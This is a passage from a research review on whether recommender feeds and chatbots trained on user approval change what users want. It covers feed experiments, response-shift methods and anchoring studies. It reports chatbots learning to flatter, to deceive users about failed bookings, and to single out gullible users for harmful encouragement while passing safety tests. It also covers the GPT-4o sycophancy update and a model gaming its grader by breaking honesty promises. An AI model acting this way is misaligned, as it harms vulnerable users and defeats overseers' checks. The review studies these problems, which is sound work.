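After the experiment ended, the differences "quickly dissipated", and listeners on average went back to what they would have done anyway. This is direct evidence against a lasting change in this case, but the test was weak. The shelf vanished as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so many of the people it worked on saw it only briefly.

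In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), over 300 Spotify users each chose an unfamiliar or less familiar genre and explored it with a special tool in four sessions over six weeks. By the last session, their most-played tracks had moved somewhat closer to the genre. But they had picked the genre themselves, and everyone used the tool, so there is no comparison group to show how far their listening would have moved without it. The tool also saved its playlists to their Spotify accounts, and playing those could itself have changed their most-played tracks. Liang and Willemsen did randomize whether the first playlist leaned toward the user's existing taste or toward the genre's typical songs. This affected the settings people picked in the second session, but the effect then faded.

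Some effects last for a month. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* reports an experiment in which Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist suggested new songs to listeners up to three times. A month later, the listeners said whether they had gone back to the songs. The more often a song had been suggested to them, the more likely they were to say they had returned to it. This effect on behavior is fairly innocent. Someone who goes back to a song may have acquired a taste for it, or may have needed a few hearings to notice that it was their kind of music.

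### Why the results conflict

| Study | Exposure | Attitudes or tastes | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | About 20 tweets | Slightly worse feelings about opponents | After each tweet |
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | Policy views mostly unmoved | Right after viewing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | About 2 degrees in 100 toward the other party | The next day |
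| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Issue opinions moved when the algorithm came on, not when it went off | While still on the assigned feed |
| Holtz and colleagues | Up to 2 weeks | More podcasts, from fewer categories | After the experiment; effects gone |
| Liang and Willemsen | 6 weeks | Top tracks somewhat closer to a chosen genre | Final session |
| *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* | Up to 3 suggestions of a song | More returns to the song | One month later |

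All of these studies test for some kind of exposure effect. Only the podcast experiment and the repeated-song study checked whether a change lasted well after the recommendations had stopped, and their results point in different directions. None of the studies tests selection for influence.

The best-known null result comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that these users saw very different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. This doesn't show that the algorithm has no political effect, though many readers took it that way.

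Suppose an algorithm shifts an opinion by d within a few weeks. If researchers switch it on for people who have never had it, those people will end up differing from their comparison group by d. If researchers instead switch it off for people who have had it for years, the result depends on whether the shift lasts. If the shift fades without the algorithm, these people will differ by −d from those who kept it. If the shift stays, both groups still have it and the difference is zero. Researchers who find no difference after switching the algorithm off therefore can't tell whether it had a permanent effect or none.

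Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off. Switching it on moved the opinion index by 0.12 standard deviations. If that shift faded quickly without the algorithm, switching it off should have moved the index by about −0.12, but they found a change of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off group was three times as large as the switch-on group, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

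Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. The effect on people's opinions may therefore persist partly because they keep seeing these posts. People who leave a platform altogether stop seeing its posts, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. Another deactivation experiment, during the 2020 election, found fewer self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

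Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the two directions involved different people. Nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were somewhat older and more likely to have been to college. Reweighting the samples to match on such traits barely changed the results, but people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to losing it, and the survey didn't measure that.

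Brief exposure explains some of the null results but probably not all of them. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, yet many of those experiments changed opinions. Their own 23 minutes of exposure is long by that standard but very short compared with years of daily use. Duration also can't explain why one week of reranking on X changed feelings toward the other party when seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. The treatments differed more than the durations. Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment targeted hostile posts, whereas switching on X's algorithm changed almost everything in the feed at once, including 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 21% more from entertainment accounts.

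Recommendations probably also have less effect on people whose tastes or views are already settled. The Spotify experiment recruited people who had never streamed a podcast on the app, while most American adults have had years to form a view on gun control. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's own choices changed their preferences mainly when those preferences started out weak or uncertain. If the same is true of recommendations, researchers are more likely to find the effect in tastes that people form from scratch on a platform than in political attitudes.

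All of these experiments also compare users with other users on the same platform, so they miss any effect on both groups. If writers learn that an engagement ranking shows angry posts to more people, everyone's feed gets angrier, including chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison can't capture this.

### Would users choose this content on reflection?

The influence of engagement ranking is less worrying if people want what it shows them than if they would turn it down when asked. Milli and colleagues asked participants about each tweet, and whether they wanted to be shown others like it. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations, which doesn't support the popular view that people dislike what the algorithm picks. Political tweets were the only exception,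 with the algorithm's picks rated 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for politics at least, more engagement went with less of what users said they wanted.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People who reflect on what they want to read may well choose fewer tweets by their opponents but just as much hostility toward them. But civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce, since each person had so few tweets to choose from and half of them were picked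 for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

Even considered answers reflect only a person's current preferences. The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week, and the algorithm had helped decide which accounts they followed. If years of use had changed what they wanted to read, that change would affect both their considered answers and the chronological feed used for comparison.

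### Did the systems learn to do it?

Real platforms plausibly have an incentive to influence what users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences might be more profitable than others. A platform may have more content that satisfies them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. It also says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The later experiments on X measure influence, but they don't show that the ranking favors certain posts because of how those posts change people.

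The X result has a simpler explanation. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the ranking favors posts that get a response. If activists' posts get a strong response, a system that optimized only for the next click would promote them, and the change in readers' opinions would be an unrewarded side effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed did become more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, but livelier posts could have caused that on the first day, before anyone had changed their mind.

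Piccardi and colleagues provide a rough check on whether more hostile users are more valuable to a platform. Neither showing people more hostile posts nor showing them fewer detectably changed how often they visited, liked or reposted, or how long they stayed. Likes and reposts rose slightly with more hostile posts and fell slightly with fewer, so a small effect is possible, and a week is a short time for a benefit to the platform to appear. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that optimizes for engagement could therefore show people more hostility just by showing them more politics.

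The incentive to change users' tastes also depends on how long the change lasts. In the user-tampering simulation, a partisan's click rate never fell back after it rose, so the system could later make up for the clicks it lost by showing a stretch of unpopular posts. If tastes revert as fast as the podcast listeners' did, much of that later gain disappears unless the system keeps influencing the user, as a daily feed easily can.

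One audit of YouTube is consistent with a recommender that responds to its users more than it influences them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed fixed rules, to separate the recommender's part in partisan viewing from the user's. Liu and colleagues report that, in this audit, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting a bot's extremist viewing history once the bot switched to moderate videos. A bot has no θ to change, so the audit can show what YouTube would recommend but not how the recommendations would affect a viewer.

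In two of the experiments, we know that the systems changed people without having been trained or selected for their influence. Spotify's neural network predicted which podcasts people would follow, using data from before the experiment, and Spotify didn't update its picks as people listened. Piccardi and colleagues wrote their reranking rule themselves.

The record on X's own ranking is less complete. According to Milli and colleagues, in April 2023, three months before the seven-week experiment began, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. These rewards have a very short horizon. But Twitter also ran live tests of its ranking, and such tests could favor a version that changes its users, as Pinterest's could. None of these experiments examined whether that had happened.

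## Do chatbots trained on user approval learn to influence the user?

Outsiders can measure how a feed affects people, but they rarely see how the company trained it. With chatbots, researchers have run the training themselves and recorded what a model learns from the approval of simulated users. Other teams have studied real people talking to flattering chatbots, but those chatbots weren't learning from them. None of these studies trained a chatbot on real people's approval and then checked whether those people had changed.

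### Learning from a thumbs-up

ChatGPT and similar products let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Developers like these votes because they cost nothing and come from customers. But they don't suit ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a rater to compare two answers to the same prompt. *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) trains a model on single answers marked good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

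Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to find out what a chatbot would learn from users' votes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and gave almost no harmful replies. In each round, the current model talked to users played by other language models, the simulation rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the model on the best and worst of them. About 128,000 starting prompts covered four kinds of conversation.

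Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the method cannot plan a strategy. It samples replies and reinforces the ones users liked, so slight differences among mostly decent replies were probably enough to start the shift toward harmful behavior.

| Conversation | Prompts | What earns approval | What the model learned | Route to approval |
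|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | Telling users what they want to hear |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views | Telling users what they want to hear |
| Booking help | 12,800 | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Misleading users, or changing what they want |
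| Action advice | 25,600 | A good experience after a risky act | To leave out the risks | Changing what users do |

In therapy conversations and on political questions, the model pleased users without changing them. Someone who badly wants a drink and is encouraged to have one rates the reply highly by standards they already had, so θ does not change. The encouragement harms their health, or a later self who regrets the drink.

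In the booking task, the model mostly influences users by deceiving them. The user can't see that the booking tool has returned an error, so the model can report a success and get their approval before they find out. But the model also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. If this persuades the user not to go, the failed booking no longer matters. The model has then slightly changed what the user wants, and unlike when it lies about the booking, there is no false claim for them to discover later.

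Action advice is the closest of the four to Alice's case. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's advice affects whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good time and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues built this payoff into the simulation and call the setup unrealistic. Leaving out the drawbacks is also partly misleading. The experiment shows a model learning to sway a decision, but the simulated user exists for only two turns and so has no lasting taste to measure.

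The experiment doesn't settle how much the horizon matters. Therapy talk and political questions each last a single turn, so flattery is rewarded immediately and, as expected, even a myopic system learned to flatter. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method and still expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective.

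### When the model knows who is judging

The prompt usually reveals nothing about the paid rater who will judge the reply, so the model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, except when raters chat with the model themselves. But users vote on replies to their own questions, and their earlier messages may show that they are lonely, trusting or hard to fool.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 98 of every 100 users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while the other two have the reverse preferences. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by being honest with everyone, which gets approval 78.8% of the time. Encouraging everyone would get only 21.2%. A model that can tell the groups apart can reach 80% by encouraging only those two users and being honest with the rest. Average approval rises by only 1.2 percentage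 points, which a developer could easily miss, but the two susceptible users now get harmful encouragement every time.

Williams and colleagues tested this in therapy conversations. They had a language model write background details suggesting that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background details distinguished the two groups by cues other than gullibility.

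Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Screening out harmful conversations before training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, so the model looked safer than it was. These tests also mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

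Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The lack of real users is a bigger limitation. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users, since that is enough for the behavior to emerge. This is a fairly good defense of the finding about targeting, but it doesn't establish how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal.

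### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with more weight on users' votes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company responded by changing the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

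The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In a statement of April 29, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This account fits the simulation, but because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the votes.

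User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch. In a live test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the version based on the users' response. So even if OpenAI had left the votes out of training, the live test might still have favored a flattering version over a blunter one.

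The episode shows that a model can please users in ways its developer later regrets, but not that the users changed. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it spotted the problem, so some users evidently still objected after a few days of flattery.

### Pleasing whoever gives the reward

A model might learn flattery as a habit because flattering replies earned rewards, or it might learn more generally to predict what its grader wants and provide it. A habit of flattery might not extend to other ways of raising the score, but a model that tracks its grader could use any that work.

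A model that follows the grader is hard to distinguish by observation from one that follows the developers, because the two behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They then trained each copy further on invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. Finally, they gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

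A copy of the model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*.

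This study uses "grader" for any process that scores the model. Its graders were mostly automatic, not people whose tastes a model could alter. Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking depends on the setting, and that a model might rely on rough rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Their result makes it more plausible that a chatbot could come to treat a user's approval as a goal in itself, but it isn't evidence that any chatbot has tried to change a user to win that approval.

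### How sycophantic recent models are

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told it to be mildly sycophantic, and one told it to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the baseline, didn't specify a manner.

| Behavior | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
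|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict of blame | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly disputes its answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct on general knowledge, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The last row shows that the instructions barely changed what the model could answer when users weren't pressing it. The baseline also agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the question set, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a poem or an argument, the baseline's feedback was more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

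The baseline yields to the user on facts far less than the strongly sycophantic version does, but a user's fondness for a poem sways both just as easily. A single sycophancy score would hide much of this variation.

Other models are probably similar. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. The models' average was close to that of the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the way the user was leaning. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models. All of these figures measure what models write, not how it affects the reader.

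### Pleased, deceived or changed

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves more in the right than those who got a critical one, by about 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by about 0.5 points. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

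This looks like what the theory of changed evaluators predicts, since people changed and the ratings rose. But the study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so the same difference between the groups could have arisen if flattery had no effect and criticism made people feel more guilty. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

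The change in the people also may not be what raised the ratings. People may simply enjoy being told they're right, so the result isn't evidence of an incentive to influence them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this question. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants discussed divisive topics such as gun rights and abortion with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them. The validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging one did the reverse. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove people's enjoyment. A chatbot trained on enjoyment would therefore learn to validate. It might also learn to present one-sided facts, if validation usually involves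 them, but the resulting change in attitudes would be a side effect that the training didn't reward.

In that study, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Only the more extreme versions sometimes did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most direct test of whether an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first reported which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The group that decided alone is a baseline, which the conflict experiments lacked.

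The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but talking to it narrowed the gap between the choices of people leaning one way and those leaning the other by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it less, so flattery had an effect, but even that version didn't push people significantly further apart than if they had decided alone.

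This is probably because the replies also contained useful information. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of chatbots' influence on people's decisions is good advice. For choices that depend on taste, such as how generous to be, the experiment can't show whether people learned something relevant or came to care about different things.

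Users didn't reward the extra sycophancy either. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain got a compatible result from 200 people who discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. (The objective version may also have been colder in tone, so the penalty may not be for disagreement alone.)

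These ratings suggest that approval rises with sycophancy up to roughly the level of today's models, then levels off or falls. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one, so they would have seen only the rise. If this pattern holds, training on average approval would push a blunt model toward flattery but would not make an already flattering one much worse. A few users may still reward more flattery than the average user does, and the model in the simulated training learned to pick out such users.

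The policy discussions also show how easy it is to mistake pleasing users for changing their minds. People changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of discussions, but it isn't clear how many would have done so anyway, because there was no group that skipped the chat. The share was also similar for every version, between 36% and 39%. However, the objective version shook people's confidence more often than the baseline did, in 14% of discussions compared with 4%.

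Some studies are about deceived users. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic assistants misled novices trying to solve technical problems. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study how flattering answers affect what people believe. Conlon and Schwardmann cite that paper as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias in a classic reasoning puzzle. Both the technical problems and the puzzle have right answers that don't depend on the user.

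The experiments described so far measured people right after a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had participants talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. The title gives the main finding, which is a change in how people experience their relationships with others. This change is closer to θ than an opinion about one quarrel is, because a person who finds friends tiring may judge the chatbot more kindly by comparison. A survey at the end of the three weeks can't show whether the change lasts after people stop using the chatbot.

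### How users rate conversations that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in real use. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The classification covered three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

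They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, which they immediately regretted. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted. That category is the closest to a changed θ, but a transcript is a poor place to look for it because people who have taken on a chatbot's standards have little reason to mention it.

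Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. This low share is partly a result of the method, because the classifier treated expressions of regret as one sign that users had acted against their values. Even so, the contrast shows that votes can pick up harms that users recognize, such as sending a message they regret, but not a new belief in a conspiracy theory, because users who hold that belief are grateful for the chatbot's help.

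These figures don't show that the chatbot caused the beliefs or that the beliefs caused the high ratings. Users often arrived with a suspicion and asked for confirmation, and they might have been just as pleased with anyone who agreed. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, but the logs come from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong. They can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the users would have become deluded anyway.

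Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reward such replies. They used one of Anthropic's reward models, which had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose the best from larger and larger batches. If it favored replies that took over the user's judgment, their share of the winners should have risen as the batches grew, but it hardly changed in either direction. The reward model did little to encourage such replies and didn't reliably discourage them, whereas users' own votes tended to favor the conversations that carried the risk.

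## How can a change in the person be told apart from a better service?

Suppose the average rating on a film site rises from 3.4 to 3.8 stars in a year. The site may have become better at finding films its members enjoy, its members may have become easier to please, or the mix of films they rate may have changed. Chen and colleagues point out that people rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. Members who learn to avoid bad films will push the average up even if their tastes stay the same. More ratings of the same kind won't show which of these changes happened. Researchers need another measurement, such as how the same people now judge a film they rated a year ago.

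### How patients' standards change

Health researchers face this problem when they ask patients to rate their own health. A patient may give the same answer before and after a treatment because nothing has improved, or because she is much better and now expects more. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* uses the term *response shift* for cases where a change in the patient's condition can't fully explain the change in her answers.

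Response shift comes in three kinds. *Recalibration* is a change in a patient's internal standard of measurement. A patient who once rated an ache a 6 might rate the same ache a 3 after experiencing much worse pain. *Reprioritization* is a change in how much different parts of life matter to her, as when a patient who can no longer run comes to care more about seeing friends. *Reconceptualization* is a change in what she thinks the question is about. For example, *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes patients who, before treatment, had never considered bodily symptoms when they thought about depression.

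Reprioritization and reconceptualization are changes in θ, because they alter what the patient values or takes into account. Recalibration is harder to classify, because the formula for M includes her judgment but doesn't include how she turns it into a number. She may start using the numbers differently even though what she cares about hasn't changed. An engineer can calibrate a thermometer against one of known accuracy, but a self-report has no such external standard because each respondent is their own standard, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains.

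The *then-test* is a way to look for recalibration. Suppose a patient rates her knee at 40 out of 100 before surgery and at 60 six months later. Researchers then ask her to use her present standards to rate the knee as it was before surgery, and she says 25. Her original ratings show an improvement of 20 points, but by her present standards the improvement is 35, and the researchers attribute the 15-point difference to recalibration.

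The main objection is that she may remember the knee as worse than it was. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients who had knee ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method separates recall error from a changed standard. It counts only shifts of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale as meaningful. This excludes small random errors, but if most patients remembered their knees as 12 points worse than they were, those errors would still count as meaningful shifts. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried adjusting the then-test for recall bias among older hospital patients, and concluded that this bias probably affects what such patients report.

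Even if people remember perfectly, the then-test answers only part of the question. Alice rated dull healthy meals 5 before the assistant soothed her, and afterward she rates fast food 9. If she would now rate the dull meals 2, the drop from 5 shows that she has changed. But the corrected improvement is 7 points, up from 4 in the raw ratings, even though the earlier Alice would have called the switch to fast food a loss of 4. The correction makes the assistant look better because it judges both meals by her current standards.

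A film, unlike a knee, stays the same, so a film site can avoid some of the trouble with memory by having members rewatch an old favorite and rate it again. Health researchers approximate this with *vignettes*, written descriptions of health states that patients rate at different times. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that this method assumes people rate the vignettes as they would rate their own health. The paper also examines statistical methods that look for shifts in the pattern of answers, which assume that most of the sample shifts in the same direction. In the chatbot training by Williams and colleagues, harmful behavior emerged when only 2% of users were susceptible, and a method that relies on a majority shifting would probably miss those users.

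Interviews can help because people can explain their answers. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 qualitative or mixed-methods studies and found evidence for all three kinds of shift. Patients recalibrated, for instance, by comparing themselves with people who were more ill. In one study, patients with urinary, bowel or sexual problems didn't count these as health problems when they filled in the questionnaire. In 10 of the 14 studies, however, the researchers raised other possible explanations, such as poor recall or difficulty putting feelings into words.

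### Does a displayed rating change taste, or only the report of it?

When people are shown a predicted rating, their own ratings shift toward it, an example of what psychologists call *anchoring*. An anchored rating is no longer an independent check on the system.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ran three laboratory experiments to test whether a recommender's predicted ratings influence people's own ratings. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. The experimenters showed some of them an invented rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5 and said it was a recommender's prediction of how they would rate the show. People who saw the high prediction before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78. A control group that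 saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

A further experiment used jokes and a real recommendation algorithm. Each of 61 people rated 50 jokes, and the algorithm used those ratings to predict how they would rate other jokes. The researchers then altered many of the predictions by up to 1.5 stars before displaying them. On average, people's ratings moved 0.35 stars in the same direction for every star added or taken away. The size of the effect varied a lot between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

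Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts 4 stars for a joke that someone would otherwise have given 3. At the average rate, seeing the prediction moves the person's rating to 3.35. The measured error then falls from 1 star to 0.65, but only because the prediction influenced the person's answer.

In the comedy experiment, some participants saw the prediction only after they had finished watching. The effect was about the same, with average ratings of 3.43 stars for the high prediction and 2.88 for the low one. A prediction shown after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed it, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably happens when people work out their answer. When the experimenters described the recommender as an early version still in testing, the difference between high and low shrank to 0.25 stars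 and was no longer significant. This suggests that people treated the prediction as evidence, since a mere anchor would have had the same effect however the experimenters described the system.

These results fit a change in what people report better than a change in their taste, but the distinction may not be that clean. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), describes the prediction as an anchor for a "constructed preference". On this view, someone who has watched an unremarkable comedy may have no settled opinion of it until asked. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* instead treats anchored ratings as a distorted view of what people prefer, and one of its two remedies is an algorithm that adjusts the ratings afterward. That adjustment makes sense only if people already had a preference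 that the anchor distorted.

Prices provide some evidence that recommendations change more than how people use the star scale. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations affected how much participants were willing to pay for songs, even when they had to listen to a sample before naming a price. A change in price is harder to dismiss as a change in how someone uses a scale, but people also make up prices on the spot. To find out whether tastes had changed, researchers would need to come back weeks later and see what people chose with no prediction on display. The television and joke experiments collected only immediate ratings.

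### Clicks on things people did not favor at first

A then-test isn't possible with clicks, because nobody asks the user for an opinion. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) instead measured preferences before the recommender started. They had simulated users score every item one at a time, so other items couldn't influence the scores, and labeled each user's top-scoring items as favorites. Then they ran different algorithms on these users and recorded how often the users clicked and what share of the clicks went to favorites.

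Their *manipulation score* compares the algorithm's list, D, with the same items in an unbiased order, U, based on the user's starting preferences. With C for the click rate and F for the favorites' share of clicks, the score is

exp( max{(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0} )

A list scores 1 if it neither lowers the favorites' share of clicks (F) nor raises the click rate (C). Suppose that ten items in the unbiased order get four clicks, three of them on favorites, while the algorithm's order gets five clicks, also with three on favorites. F falls from 0.75 to 0.6, C rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the score is about 1.25. The user clicked on as many favorites as before and on one other item, and the score is the same whether that extra click was a waste of time or led to a pleasant discovery.

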